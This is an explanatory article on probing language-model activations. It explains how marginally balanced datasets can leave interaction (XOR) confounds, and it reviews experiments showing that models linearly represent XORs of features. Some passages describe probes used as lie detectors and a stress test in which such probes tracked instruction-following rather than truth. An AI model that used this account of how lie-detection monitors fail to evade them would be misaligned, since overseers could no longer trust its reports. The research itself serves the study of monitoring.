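# Marginal and Joint Balancing of Probing Datasets, and the Interaction Confounds Between Them

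## Probes, labels and the variables that get in the way

A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal state of a neural network, usually a language model, to find out whether that state carries some property of the text being processed, such as whether a statement is true or a review is favourable. Some researchers hope to use probes as lie detectors, since a probe works from what happens inside the model and need not rely on the model's output. But if the true statements in the training data are mostly short and the false ones mostly long, the probe may learn to detect short sentences instead of true ones. Researchers therefore balance probing datasets so that truth does not correlate with length, topic or grammar. They can balance one variable at a time (marginal balancing) or every combination of the variables (joint balancing). Marginal balancing is easier, but it can leave an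 interaction confound, which is a combination of variables that predicts the label although no single variable does.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists, each layer adding its output to what it received. The numbers at a given layer are the model's *activations*. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) fed LLaMA3-8B true and false statements one at a time and, for each statement, recorded the 4,096 activations for its last token at layer 12. They chose the last token because earlier experiments, which copied activations from one run of a model into another and watched the output change, had found information about a statement's truth there. Using these activations as coordinates makes each statement a point in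 a space of 4,096 dimensions.

A *linear probe* cuts that space in two with a flat surface. Write **h** for the activations of one statement and *y* for its *label*, the property that the probe should detect, with *y* = +1 for true and *y* = −1 for false. The probe consists of one weight per coordinate, collected in a vector **w**, and an offset *b*. Its score is

*s*(**h**) = **w** · **h** + *b*

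and a positive score counts as a prediction of "true". The usual way to find the weights is logistic regression, which picks the **w** and *b* that make the average of log(1 + e^(−*y s*(**h**))) as small as possible over the training statements. That penalty is close to zero when the score lies far out on the correct side and grows steadily as it moves out on the wrong side. A simpler method skips the optimisation: average the activations of the true statements, subtract the average for the false ones, and use the difference as **w**. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that on larger models such difference-of-means probes carried over to new datasets about as well as logistic regression did. They trained each probe on a random 80% of a dataset and tested it on the other 20%, or on a different dataset altogether.

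The language model stays frozen throughout. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the term "probe" for these classifiers and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a system without disturbing it. The paper probed image classifiers. In one of them, ResNet-50, probe error fell almost without interruption from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last.

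The classifier is kept this simple because a more powerful one might work out the property itself, and its success would then reflect the probe rather than the model. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a test of this by Hewitt and Liang, who gave words random labels that a probe can match only by memorising them. Linear probes tended to do much better on the real property than on the random labels, while the gap was narrow for non-linear probes. Simple probes also seem to lose little performance. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained probes to detect a model's fabrications, and plain logistic regression matched or beat twelve more elaborate designs, with an AUROC of 0.952. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and a value near 0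 means that the probe ranks the examples in reverse.

### What accuracy leaves open

An accurate linear probe shows that the activations contain information that correlates with the label in this dataset, and that a linear boundary can pick out. It does not show that the model uses this information. Belinkov discusses experiments in which Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from a model's representations. They found that removing a property that probes detect accurately could do little harm to the model's predictions. Accuracy also doesn't show which property the probe detects, which depends partly on the composition of the dataset.

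Let T be the property we want to measure and N some other property, each coded 0 or 1. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) compares the score T with the score T + ½N. The second score is 1 or 1.5 for every positive example and 0 or 0.5 for every negative one. All positives still rank above all negatives, so both scores have an AUROC of 1, although only the first measures T alone.

Klein then looked for the same effect in real probes. One task was to tell biographies of surgeons from biographies of nurses. In the training data, nine in ten surgeons had one gender and nine in ten nurses had the other. On the model Qwen2.5-7B, 65 of the 70 standard probes were statistically equivalent to the best one, whose AUROC was 0.998. Klein next had a language model swap the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name in each test biography and leave the rest unchanged. The scores of those 65 probes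 moved by 9% to 42% of the distance between the average surgeon's score and the average nurse's. The accuracy figures did not distinguish the probes at the two ends of that range. When the training data paired gender and occupation evenly, the systematic shift mostly disappeared.

A probe can also appear to detect truth when it is detecting how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark trained some probes on text unrelated to factual claims, where the classes differed only in whether the last token was a likely or an unlikely continuation. These probes did well at separating true from false translations of Spanish words, because the true statements in that dataset tended to be the more probable ones (a correlation of 0.95). They did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated.

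In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told it to answer in square brackets. They then had lie-detection probes score two prepared answers, a correct one that broke the formatting rule, "(13)", and a wrong one that followed it, "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes tended to rank the wrong answers above the correct ones, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39, and the exception ranked answers the wrong way round on some of the other tests. The probe that scored 0.03 had scored 0.91 at separating honest answers from falsehoods that the model told while playing a role. The best explanation is that these probes had learned to detect obedience to instructions, which went along with truth in their training data. The 0.91 is also suspect, because the honest answers all came with one system prompt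 (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and the falsehoods with others, so the prompt alone was enough to tell them apart.

### Nuisance variables

Gender, probability and obedience are *nuisance variables* in these examples, which are properties of the text that the probe should ignore. We write a nuisance variable as *z* and call it a *confound* if it predicts the label in the training data.

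An invented dataset of 400 statements illustrates this. Half are about geography and half about biology, modeled on two of the collections that Bürger and colleagues used. Those collections contain sentences like "The city of Bhopal is in India" (true) and "The giant anteater is a fish" (false). Half are affirmative and half negated, a difference that Bürger and colleagues call *polarity*. Inserting "not" negates a statement and reverses its truth value, so "The giant anteater is not a fish" is true. Half of the statements are short and half are long.

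A probe could use any of the three variables to predict the label. If most of the biology statements were false, for example, it could score well by recognising biology. Subject matter is easy to find in activations, and Marks and Tegmark saw statements ending in "China" cluster together whether or not they were true. Polarity is a well-known problem in natural language inference, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The people who wrote the contradictions often just negated the first sentence, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that the phrase "nobody is" always came with the label "contradiction". Length could also predict the label, because a writer who takes care to make true statements exact may well make them longer. *Linear representations of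 grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that the accuracy of probes separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences varied with how similar the datasets were in sentence length and vocabulary, although it concludes that a general signal of grammaticality remained beyond these similarities.

A probe can learn an association that exists only in its training set. In Klein's product reviews, writers referred to themselves about equally often whether they liked the product or not. Once Klein sampled the training reviews so that first-person wording and negative sentiment coincided nine times in ten, adding or removing an "I" shifted the typical probe's score by 12% to 17% of the gap between the classes. Negation, which really is more common in negative reviews, shifted it by only 5% or 6% under the same sampling. This is good news for dataset builders, who control the composition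 of the training set.

### Marginal and joint balance

The most basic precaution is to balance the labels. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), a study of invented references, discarded examples until positives and negatives were equal in number, because otherwise a probe that always guessed the more common class would look accurate. *Stratified balancing* extends this precaution to a nuisance variable. The dataset builder groups the statements by the value of that variable, then drops statements or writes new ones to balance the labels within each group.

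If this succeeds for topic, for polarity and for length, each taken separately, the dataset has *marginal balance*: the label has the same distribution at every value of each nuisance variable taken alone. In symbols, for every nuisance variable *z*ⱼ and every value *v* that it takes,

P(*y* = +1 | *z*ⱼ = *v*) = P(*y* = +1).

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) discuss the same condition for single words. They trace it to Gardner and colleagues, who called a dataset "competent" if every label is equally probable given any one word.

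A *cell* is one combination of values of all the nuisance variables, such as "geography, negated, short". Two topics, two polarities and two lengths make eight cells. A dataset has *joint balance* if the label has the same distribution in every cell. Joint balance guarantees marginal balance. For example, the geography statements fill four cells, and if half the statements in each cell are true, then half of all the geography statements are true. Marginal balance does not guarantee joint balance, as the counts for the 400 statements show. Each count is half short statements and half long ones, so we can leave length out and work with four cells.

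| Group | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography, affirmative | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Geography, negated | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Biology, affirmative | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Biology, negated | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| All geography | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| All biology | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| All affirmative | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| All negated | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The lower four rows are perfectly balanced, so someone who knows only a statement's topic or only its polarity can do no better than chance at guessing whether it is true. But the rule "call it true if it is affirmative geography or negated biology, and false otherwise" is right for 70 statements in each cell, or 280 out of 400 (70%), without using any facts about the subject, such as whether Bhopal is in India.

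Such counts can arise from ordinary dataset construction. A dataset might start with 100 affirmative statements about geography, 70 of them true, and 100 about biology, 30 of them true. Truth is then balanced overall but not within each topic. The builder next adds the negation of every statement. Each negation has the opposite truth value, so the negated geography statements split 30/70, the negated biology statements split 70/30, and all the marginal totals come to exactly 100. Adding the negations balances truth within each topic but also creates the pattern across the cells.

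### The XOR pattern

That pattern is the *XOR* ("exclusive or") of the features "is about geography" and "is negated". It is true when exactly one of them is true.

| About geography? | Negated? | XOR | Label of most statements in the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true | true |
| yes | yes | false | false |
| no | no | false | false |
| no | yes | true | true |

XOR can also be written as a product. If we code topic as +1 for geography and −1 for biology, and polarity as +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated, their product is +1 in the first and last rows and −1 in the middle two, which matches the XOR column. Coding negated statements as +1 and affirmative ones as −1 would flip every sign in the product, so XOR equals the product up to sign.

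Schwartz and Stanovsky give an example with four phrases, where "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" are labelled negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label, but the pair of words determines it. The combination predicts the label in their example because it carries the meaning of the phrase, whereas in the 400 statements the link is an accident of how the dataset was put together.

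No straight line can separate the true cells of a two-dimensional XOR from the false ones. If the four cells are the corners of a square, with *x*₁ = 1 for geography and 0 for biology, and *x*₂ = 1 for negated and 0 for affirmative, the XOR is true at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and false at (0, 0) and (1, 1). A separating line would need a score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* that is positive at the first two corners and negative at the other two. But the scores in each pair add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b*, which would have to be both positive and negative. Geometrically, the two pairs lie on diagonals that cross at the center of the square, so the center would have to fall on both sides of the line.

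The best line cuts off one corner, getting three cells right and one wrong, for 240 correct answers out of 400 (60%). Logistic regression on these two coordinates would not find such a line, because neither coordinate is correlated with the label. Its loss is smallest when both weights are zero, which gives every statement the same score.

Adding a third coordinate that holds the XOR makes the cells linearly separable, because a plane perpendicular to that axis divides them by XOR value. A probe on LLaMA3-8B has 4,096 coordinates, and language models may represent some XORs along directions like this.

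## Why balancing one variable at a time is not enough

Marginal balance still allows many combinations of variables to predict the label, including the XOR of topic and polarity. We can find the others by writing the label's average in each cell as a sum of products of the nuisance variables. Balancing one variable at a time sets only a few terms of that sum to zero and does not constrain the rest.

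### The label as a sum of products

Code every nuisance variable as +1 or −1, as before. Because *y* is also +1 or −1, its average within a cell, E[*y* | *z*], is the share of true statements minus the share of false ones, so a cell that splits 70/30 has an average of 0.4. With two nuisance variables, we can write any four cell averages as

E[*y* | *z*] = *c*₀ + *c*₁*z*₁ + *c*₂*z*₂ + *c*₁₂*z*₁*z*₂

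We calculate a coefficient by multiplying each cell average by the matching product's value in that cell, then averaging over the cells. In the 400 statements, the cell averages are 0.4, −0.4, −0.4 and 0.4, in the order of the earlier table. The product of topic and polarity is +1, −1, −1 and +1 in the same cells, so each multiplication gives 0.4 and *c*₁₂ = 0.4. The coefficients for topic alone and polarity alone are 0, so the expansion is E[*y* | *z*] = 0.4*z*₁*z*₂.

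With *k* binary variables, the sum has one term for every subset of them, or 2ᵏ terms including the constant. The recipe for the coefficients still works because any two different products have the same sign in half of the cells and opposite signs in the other half, so the other terms cancel when you compute each coefficient. Mathematicians call this sum the Fourier expansion of a function of ±1 variables. *Distributed Source Simulation With No Communication* (2019) describes the 2ᵏ products as an orthonormal basis. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the theorem that the expansion is unique and refers to O'Donnell's 2014 textbook for the proofs.

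Suppose for now that all the cells hold the same number of texts. The average label is then *c*₀ + *c*₁ among texts with *z*₁ = +1 and *c*₀ − *c*₁ among texts with *z*₁ = −1, because every other term cancels. Marginal balance makes these two averages equal, so *c*₁ must be zero. The same is true of every other single-variable coefficient, but marginal balance doesn't constrain the coefficients of the products.

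*t-way balance* requires the label to have the same distribution at every combination of values of any *t* nuisance variables. For two-way balance, the four averages *c*₀ ± *c*₁ ± *c*₂ ± *c*₁₂ must be equal, so *c*₁₂ must be zero, as well as *c*₁ and *c*₂. In general, *t*-way balance makes the coefficient of every product of up to *t* variables zero, and joint balance makes every coefficient zero except the constant. If the cells are unequal in size, the coefficients no longer equal correlations, but *t*-way balance still leaves the label uncorrelated with every product of up to *t* variables. The numbers for ten binary variables are as follows.

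| Type of balance | Terms it clears | Terms it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| One-way (marginal) | 10 | 1,013 |
| Two-way | 10 + 45 = 55 | 968 |
| Three-way | 55 + 120 = 175 | 848 |
| Joint | 1,023 | 0 |

Most of the free terms will be small in a typical dataset, though few will be exactly zero. If someone assigned labels to 400 texts by flipping a coin, each product would have a correlation with the label of around 0.05, positive or negative. The largest of 1,013 such correlations would usually be about 0.17. Habits in how people build datasets, such as adding the negation of every statement, can produce much larger correlations.

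### What the lower-order checks miss

The correlation between truth and the XOR in the 400 statements is 0.4, equal to the coefficient because both variables have mean zero and the same variance. A label that is true half the time has one bit of uncertainty. Within each cell the split is 70/30, which leaves 0.88 bits, so knowing the cell provides about 0.12 bits of information about truth.

Two-way checks would catch this pattern, but they can fail in the same way one level up. Let the third variable be length, with +1 for short and −1 for long, and suppose that a statement is true exactly when *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃ = +1. With 50 statements in each of the eight cells, the counts are:

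| Topic and polarity | Short | Long | True in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography, affirmative | 50 true | 50 false | 50 of 100 |
| Geography, negated | 50 false | 50 true | 50 of 100 |
| Biology, affirmative | 50 false | 50 true | 50 of 100 |
| Biology, negated | 50 true | 50 false | 50 of 100 |

Every pair of variables passes the check, but the three variables together determine the label. The short geography statements, for instance, are 50 true affirmative ones and 50 false negated ones. A classifier with access to all three variables could therefore label every statement correctly without knowing any geography or biology.

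Cryptographers study the same property. They call a function of yes/no variables *correlation-immune* of order *k* if its value is uncorrelated with any *k* of its inputs (Canfield, Greenhill and colleagues, 2009, *Asymptotic enumeration of correlation-immune boolean functions*). The product of three variables is correlation-immune of order two.

### What a linear probe can find in such data

Whether any of this matters for a probe depends on how the language model represents the nuisance variables. Suppose that each one contributes to the activations separately:

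**h** = *f*₁(*z*₁) + *f*₂(*z*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*z*ₖ) + noise

Here each *f*ⱼ turns the value of one variable into a vector, and the noise has the same average for true and false statements. There is no truth signal in these activations, so a good probe should find nothing. With marginal balance, it does find nothing. Each *z*ⱼ has the same distribution among true statements as among false ones, so each *f*ⱼ(*z*ⱼ) has the same average in both classes, and so does their sum **h**. The covariance between **h** and the label is therefore zero. A least-squares probe chooses **w** and *b* to minimise the average of (*y* − **w** · **h** − *b*)². With zero covariance, that average equals

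Var(*y*) + Var(**w** · **h**) + (E[*y*] − E[**w** · **h**] − *b*)²

The last two terms cannot be negative, so no choice of weights gives a value below Var(*y*), which a constant score achieves. The argument also holds for variables with many values, such as a topic label with ten values or sentence length in tokens, because it requires only that *z*ⱼ has the same distribution in both classes.

Logistic regression behaves the same way. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for removing a concept from a model's activations, proves that if the classes have equal average activations, no linear predictor beats a constant under any convex loss. With a convex loss, the loss at an average score is at most the average of the losses, so replacing every text's activations with its class average never raises a linear probe's average loss. If the two class averages are equal, this replacement gives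 every text the same activations and therefore the same score, as a constant predictor would. For cross-entropy, the loss used in logistic regression, the converse also holds, so a constant is optimal only if the class averages are equal.

One additional direction is enough to break the result. Suppose that the activations for the 400 statements are

**h** = *z*₁**a**₁ + *z*₂**a**₂ + *z*₁*z*₂**p** + noise

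so that the model represents the XOR along a direction **p**. The true statements now have average activations 0.4**p** and the false ones −0.4**p**, and a difference-of-means probe points straight along **p**. If the three directions are perpendicular and the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the least-squares weights are 0.4**p** / (‖**p**‖² + σ²). When the noise is small, this probe calls statements true whenever *z*₁*z*₂ = +1, which is right for 70% of them. A less salient direction would have less influence, and how much weight real probes give to such directions is an empirical question.

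The level of balance needed to protect a probe therefore depends on which products of variables the model represents. If the activations contain products of two variables but not of three, the proof holds again under two-way balance.

In the additive case, polarity has a correlation of 0.4 with truth among the geography statements and −0.4 among the biology statements, which average to zero. A probe trained on geography alone would therefore find a signal that a probe trained on both topics would miss. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found signals of this kind in image models. They used the LEACE method to remove the difference between the average activations of images with and without some attribute, so that a linear probe fitted to all the images could not detect the attribute. But it often remained detectable among images that shared another label. This happened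 in all four general-purpose image models they tested, on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. It also happened with chest X-rays, where the attribute was the presence of a chest tube and the other label was the diagnosis. Balancing a dataset changes the mix of texts rather than the activations, but in both cases a check on the whole dataset can miss a pattern within its parts.

### A linear rule can score 75% on an XOR

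Researchers who want to know whether a model represents an XOR often train a probe to predict it. The probe can beat 50% accuracy even if the model has no XOR direction. Suppose again that the data form a square of four equal cells, and that the label is exactly the XOR of *x*₁ and *x*₂. The rule "positive if at least one of them is 1" is wrong only at (1, 1), so it scores 75%. If the label instead has a correlation *c* with the XOR, the best such rule scores ½ + *c*/4, which gives the 60% in the 400 statements.

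Any linear score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level. The score is *w*₁ and *w*₂ in the two positive cells, and 0 and *w*₁ + *w*₂ in the two negative cells. AUROC compares each positive with each negative. If *w*₁ is above zero, the first positive cell scores higher than the negative cell at 0, but the second scores lower than the negative cell at *w*₁ + *w*₂. If *w*₁ is below zero, both results reverse. The same holds for *w*₂ in the other two comparisons. The positive cells therefore score higher in exactly two of the four comparisons, counting a tie as half.

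For an XOR label, logistic regression on four exactly equal cells returns a constant, but with small inequalities between the cells, its boundary may separate one cell from the other three. Commenters discussed this possibility under *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One had looked for XORs in Pythia-70m, a very small language model, and noted that computing an OR gives about 75% accuracy. The probes beat that figure only in the last layer at training step 16,000. Another commenter tried to reproduce the post's main finding on Amazon reviews with "Alice" or "Bob" placed in front. The probes exceeded 90% on the name and on the sentiment but reached at most 75% on their XOR. The commenter had low confidence in these early results, which a probe with no XOR direction could have produced.

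He et al. point out that a linear score can have the same average in both classes and still have an AUROC other than 0.5. This can happen with three binary variables. Suppose the label is positive when an odd number of them equal 1, and the score is how many of them equal 1. The four positive cells score 1, 1, 1 and 3, and the four negative cells score 0, 2, 2 and 2. Both classes average 1.5, but the positive cells score higher in only 7 of the 16 comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.44, or 0.56 if the score is reversed. A fitted logistic probe would still output a constant, with an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit it.

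Exact balance can also push a probe's accuracy below 50%. If exactly half of the statements that mention India are true, and a random split puts more of the true ones in the training set, then the test set must contain more of the false ones. A probe that learns "India means true" in training will do worse than chance on the test set. The LessWrong post gives this explanation for some accuracies below 50% in an experiment with 3,000 statements and 5,120-dimensional activations. A commenter suggested drawing the training and test sets independently, with replacement, which removes the dependence but lets some statements appear in both.

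### Joint balance and even coverage

Joint balance removes every combination of nuisance variables as a predictor of the label. A model may also represent combinations that include the label itself, such as the XOR of truth and polarity. In ±1 coding this is the product *y* · *z*, where *z* is polarity. Its correlation with truth depends on

E[*y* · (*y* · *z*)] = E[*y*²*z*] = E[*z*]

because *y*² is always 1. The average of *z* is zero only if half of the texts are affirmative and half are negated. Balancing the labels within each group has no effect on it.

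Suppose a dataset has 180 true and 180 false affirmative statements, and 20 true and 20 false negated ones. Truth and polarity are jointly balanced because each polarity group splits evenly, so a classifier given only polarity can do no better than chance. But the feature *y* · *z* agrees with truth on all 360 affirmative statements, or 90% of the data. A probe that relied on this feature would misclassify every negated statement.

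The product *y* · *z* also has a natural meaning, since it gives the truth value of a statement with any "not" removed. For example, "The giant anteater is not a fish" is true, but "The giant anteater is a fish" is false. A language model plausibly needs to compute the truth value of the statement without "not" to work out whether the full statement is true. If all the training statements are affirmative, *y* and *y* · *z* are identical, so the data cannot distinguish a probe that tracks one from a probe that tracks the other.

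By the same calculation, the product of the label with several nuisance variables has a correlation with the label equal to the average of the nuisance product, which is E[*z*₁*z*₂] for two variables, E[*z*₁*z*₂*z*₃] for three, and so on. These averages are all zero exactly when every cell holds the same number of texts, which is *even coverage*. The original 400 statements have even coverage, with 100 in each cell, but lack joint balance, while the 360 affirmative and 40 negated statements have joint balance but lack even coverage. A dataset must meet both conditions to rule out both kinds of combination.

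For ten binary nuisance variables, joint balance sets 1,023 terms to zero and even coverage sets another 1,023 to zero. Adding overall label balance makes 2,047 conditions, which together are equivalent to spreading the texts evenly over all 2,048 combinations of label and nuisance values. That takes many texts, but weaker conditions may suffice. If the model represents the label's XOR with single nuisance variables but not with larger combinations of them, each variable only needs a 50/50 split.

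### How text classification met the problem

Researchers in natural language processing ran into these combinations before probing researchers did, because their classifiers kept finding shortcuts in the datasets. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed single-word balance as a standard for every language understanding task. Even "amazing" should not predict a positive review on its own, since a speaker of English knows that it can occur in a sarcastic or negated sentence. They argued that meaning lies in how words interact, and that a dataset should force a classifier to use these interactions. In terms of the expansion, they wanted every single-word coefficient to be zero and the label to depend only on the products.

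Real datasets are far from this standard. Gardner and colleagues model a biased annotator as someone who discards a fraction *r* of the examples that pair a word with the unexpected label. The word then goes with the expected label in 1/(2 − *r*) of the remaining cases, so discarding half of them produces a 67/33 split. Collecting more data the same way makes the bias easier to detect but does not reduce it. They tested some 28,000 words in the inference dataset SNLI and, after a strict correction for the number of tests, found a detectable association with a label for a very large number of them. Models trained on the dataset learned these associations. Given a single word as input, a model assigned 14.7 percentage points more probability to "entailment" for the 50 words most tied to that label than for the 50 least tied to it. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that single words are unnatural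 inputs, and the effect in full sentences may differ.

Many dataset builders try to remove bias by making small changes to existing examples and relabelling them. Gardner and colleagues show that, under strong independence assumptions, the practical way to make the edited examples unbiased is to have edits change the label half of the time. Inserting "not" changes it every time, which produced the XOR pattern in the 400 statements. A builder could instead negate every statement and, in a random half of the cases, also swap a fact so that the truth value flips back. The negated geography statements would then be half true and half false, though the affirmative ones would still need balancing in the original data.

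Schwartz and Stanovsky argued that balancing single words is not enough, and that balancing longer combinations is self-defeating. Their four two-word phrases are balanced for single words, but a classifier could still memorise the word pairs. It would then misjudge "not very good", because it has learned that "very good" is positive, and it would have to guess on "good" alone, which matches none of the pairs. Pairs therefore need balancing too, and so do longer combinations, for the same reason. To show why this is self-defeating, they use a training set for the XOR function, with the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. They balance the pairs by adding a copy of each input with an extra symbol in front and the opposite label. Each pair then appears equally often with both labels, and no model could learn XOR from the result. They generalise this to any dataset. If the longest text has *n* words, balancing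 every combination of up to *n* words leaves nothing to learn, because each text is itself such a combination.

The argument holds for a dataset that balances everything in the text, but a probing dataset balances only a list of nuisance variables, which rarely determine the label. "The city of Bhopal is in India" and "The city of Bhopal is in Brazil" have the same topic, polarity and length, but only the first is true. Joint balance over those three variables preserves the difference that a truth probe should detect. The argument would apply again if the builder also listed "mentions Bhopal" and "mentions India". Almost all affirmative statements with both properties would be true, and the builder could not balance that cell without writing nonsense. A list is workable only if every cell can hold texts with either label.

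Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that balancing can deprive models of useful default assumptions, such as who the current president is. This matters less for probes, because the language model acquired its knowledge before anyone built the probing dataset, and the probe only needs to learn where to read it. But their first point still applies, because jointly balancing ten variables does not control for an eleventh that nobody thought of, or for its products with the other ten.

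### Deciding what goes on the list

Gardner and colleagues admit that their choice of "simple features" is somewhat arbitrary. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that statistics alone cannot determine which features are spurious. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" might predict a positive review, but replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually doesn't change the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does. He calls a label *counterfactually invariant* to a feature if changing the feature never changes the label, and recommends focusing on features that predict the label in the data even though the label is invariant to them.

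Eisenstein uses a toy grammar to show that one criterion can hold without the other. Each sentence has a subject, a linking phrase such as "is" or "isn't", and an adjective, and it is positive if it combines "is" with a good adjective or "isn't" with a bad one. The linking phrase and the adjective are both uninformative on their own only if exactly half of the sentences in each sentiment class are negated, which becomes less likely as the grammar grows. Even then, the label depends on both of them. The sentiment is their product, as in the four phrases of Schwartz and Stanovsky, so a sentiment probe that ignored the product would be useless. The coefficients in the expansion look the same whether a product carries the meaning or is an accident of how the dataset was built, so someone who knows the task has to decide which it is. Eisenstein notes that features can be uninformative alone and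 informative together, which also limits his claim that a spurious correlation requires some single feature to be informative. No single feature is informative in the 400 statements.

Negation is difficult for his criterion because the label in his grammar depends on both the linking phrase and the adjective, so invariance gives no reason to treat negation as the nuisance and the adjective as the signal. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like these, which do affect the label, are more common in language tasks than purely irrelevant ones. Polarity in a truth dataset is one of them, because the word "not" does not indicate whether a statement is true until we know what it negates, but a truth probe must still react to it. Klein's test, which swaps the gendered words in a biography and checks that the score does not change, therefore has to be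 modified for polarity, because inserting "not" should reverse the sign of the score.

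## Evidence that language models represent XORs linearly

A linear probe can pick up the XOR of two nuisance variables only if the model's activations contain a direction for it. In the winter of 2023–24, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that language models have such directions, and Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, disagreed. Marks ran an experiment to prove Shah wrong but concluded that Shah was right, at least for the model he tested. Commenters have since added a few smaller experiments, and theorists have tried to explain why a model would represent combinations it has no apparent use for.

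### How the question arose

The disagreement began with contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that tries to find a truth direction without labels. The researcher writes each text in two versions that end in opposite answers, such as "Yes" and "No", and looks for a linear probe that gives the two versions opposite scores. A probe that only detected the word "Yes" would also do this, so CCS first subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No". Shah and colleagues added a meaningless word, "banana" or "shed", to the end of the texts, and showed that CCS could find a probe for that word instead of for the truth.

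Shah's explanation was that the probe had found the XOR of the answer and the added word. A probe for "banana" alone would give the "Yes" and "No" versions of a text the same score, because both end in the same word, but CCS requires opposite scores. Suppose the answer is coded as +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No", and the added word as +1 for "banana" and −1 for "shed". For a "banana" text, the product is +1 in the "Yes" version and −1 in the "No" version. For a "shed" text, the signs are reversed, so the two versions always get opposite scores. Subtracting the averages of the "Yes" and "No" versions doesn't remove the product either, because it averages zero in each group if half of the texts end in "banana".

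This explanation requires the model to have a direction for the product, which Marks doubted. Shah expected one here because the answer "No" is correct exactly when the preceding statement is false, so a model that judges answers needs the XOR of the answer and the statement's truth. He guessed the pattern would recur in other settings, but he did not claim it held for arbitrary features, and he thought the extra dimension might sometimes take up too much of a model's capacity. Marks tested the more general hypothesis that whenever a language model linearly represents two features, it also linearly represents their XOR, even if the model has no use for the XOR.

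The hypothesis is surprising because a model needs extra computation to make an XOR linearly readable, but not an AND or OR. Suppose that the activations for the four combinations of two features form tight clusters at the corners of a square. A line can separate any one corner from the other three, so a linear probe can read both AND and OR without further computation. The clusters have to be tight because, as one commenter pointed out, no line isolates the quarter where both features are present if the activations spread evenly over the square. An XOR needs a third direction, which the model has to compute. With that direction, a linear probe can read all 16 yes/no functions of the two features, since each is a weighted sum of a constant, the two features and their product. Without it, a linear probe can't read at least two of the 16, however the four clusters are arranged in the plane.

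Marks counted a feature as linearly represented if a linear probe could classify it accurately, although he normally reserves the term for features that the model also uses. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) draws a related distinction between storing features linearly and making them accessible to a linear probe, and shows that the two requirements limit the number of features differently. The XOR experiments test only whether a probe can recover the XORs.

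### Marks's experiment on LLaMA-2-13B

Marks used the city statements from *The Geometry of Truth* and their negations, about 1,500 of each. He put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest, which gave lines such as "Alice: The city of Turin is not in Italy." He ran them through LLaMA-2-13B and recorded the layer 14 activations for the last token, which was always a full stop. He then trained logistic regression probes on 80% of each set, about 2,400 lines, and tested them on the remaining 600.

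Marks tracked the name, the presence of "not" and the truth of the statement. Some XORs of these features, such as that of truth and negation, have a natural meaning. Whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" occurs in a line has no obvious use to a model. Yet the probes for this XOR and every other XOR that Marks tried were almost perfect on the test lines.

With 5,120 activations per line and only 2,400 training lines, logistic regression can fit almost any labelling of the training set, so only the test accuracy counts as evidence. Memorising cities would not have raised test accuracy, because a statement and its negation share a city and a name but differ in "not", so they have opposite XOR values. If one was in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe that had memorised the city would have given the wrong answer.

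Marks also checked that the probe wasn't relying on a direction for "not". He subtracted the average activations of the affirmative lines from each affirmative line, and did the same for the negated lines. In the notation used for the 400 statements, with *z*₁ for the name and *z*₂ for polarity, the activations start out as

**h** = *z*₁**a**₁ + *z*₂**a**₂ + *z*₁*z*₂**p** + noise

Each set contains as many "Alice" lines as "Bob" lines, so the first and third terms average zero within it, and the two averages are **a**₂ and −**a**₂. Subtracting them leaves

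*z*₁**a**₁ + *z*₁*z*₂**p** + noise

After centring, a linear probe can no longer tell negated lines from affirmative ones, but the XOR term is unchanged. Probes on the centred activations can still recover the XOR of name and "not", and the XOR of truth and "not". This is stronger evidence than the original result because the 75% rule, which here labels a line positive if it contains "Alice" or "not", fails when the probe can't detect "not". If **p** were zero, logistic regression would do no better than a constant prediction.

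The result did not depend on the exact wording of the lines. Marks moved the name to the end of the line and read the activations there. He also took random text that LLaMA-13B had generated and added "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed", two words unrelated to the text or to each other. Probes for the XORs were again perfect or nearly perfect.

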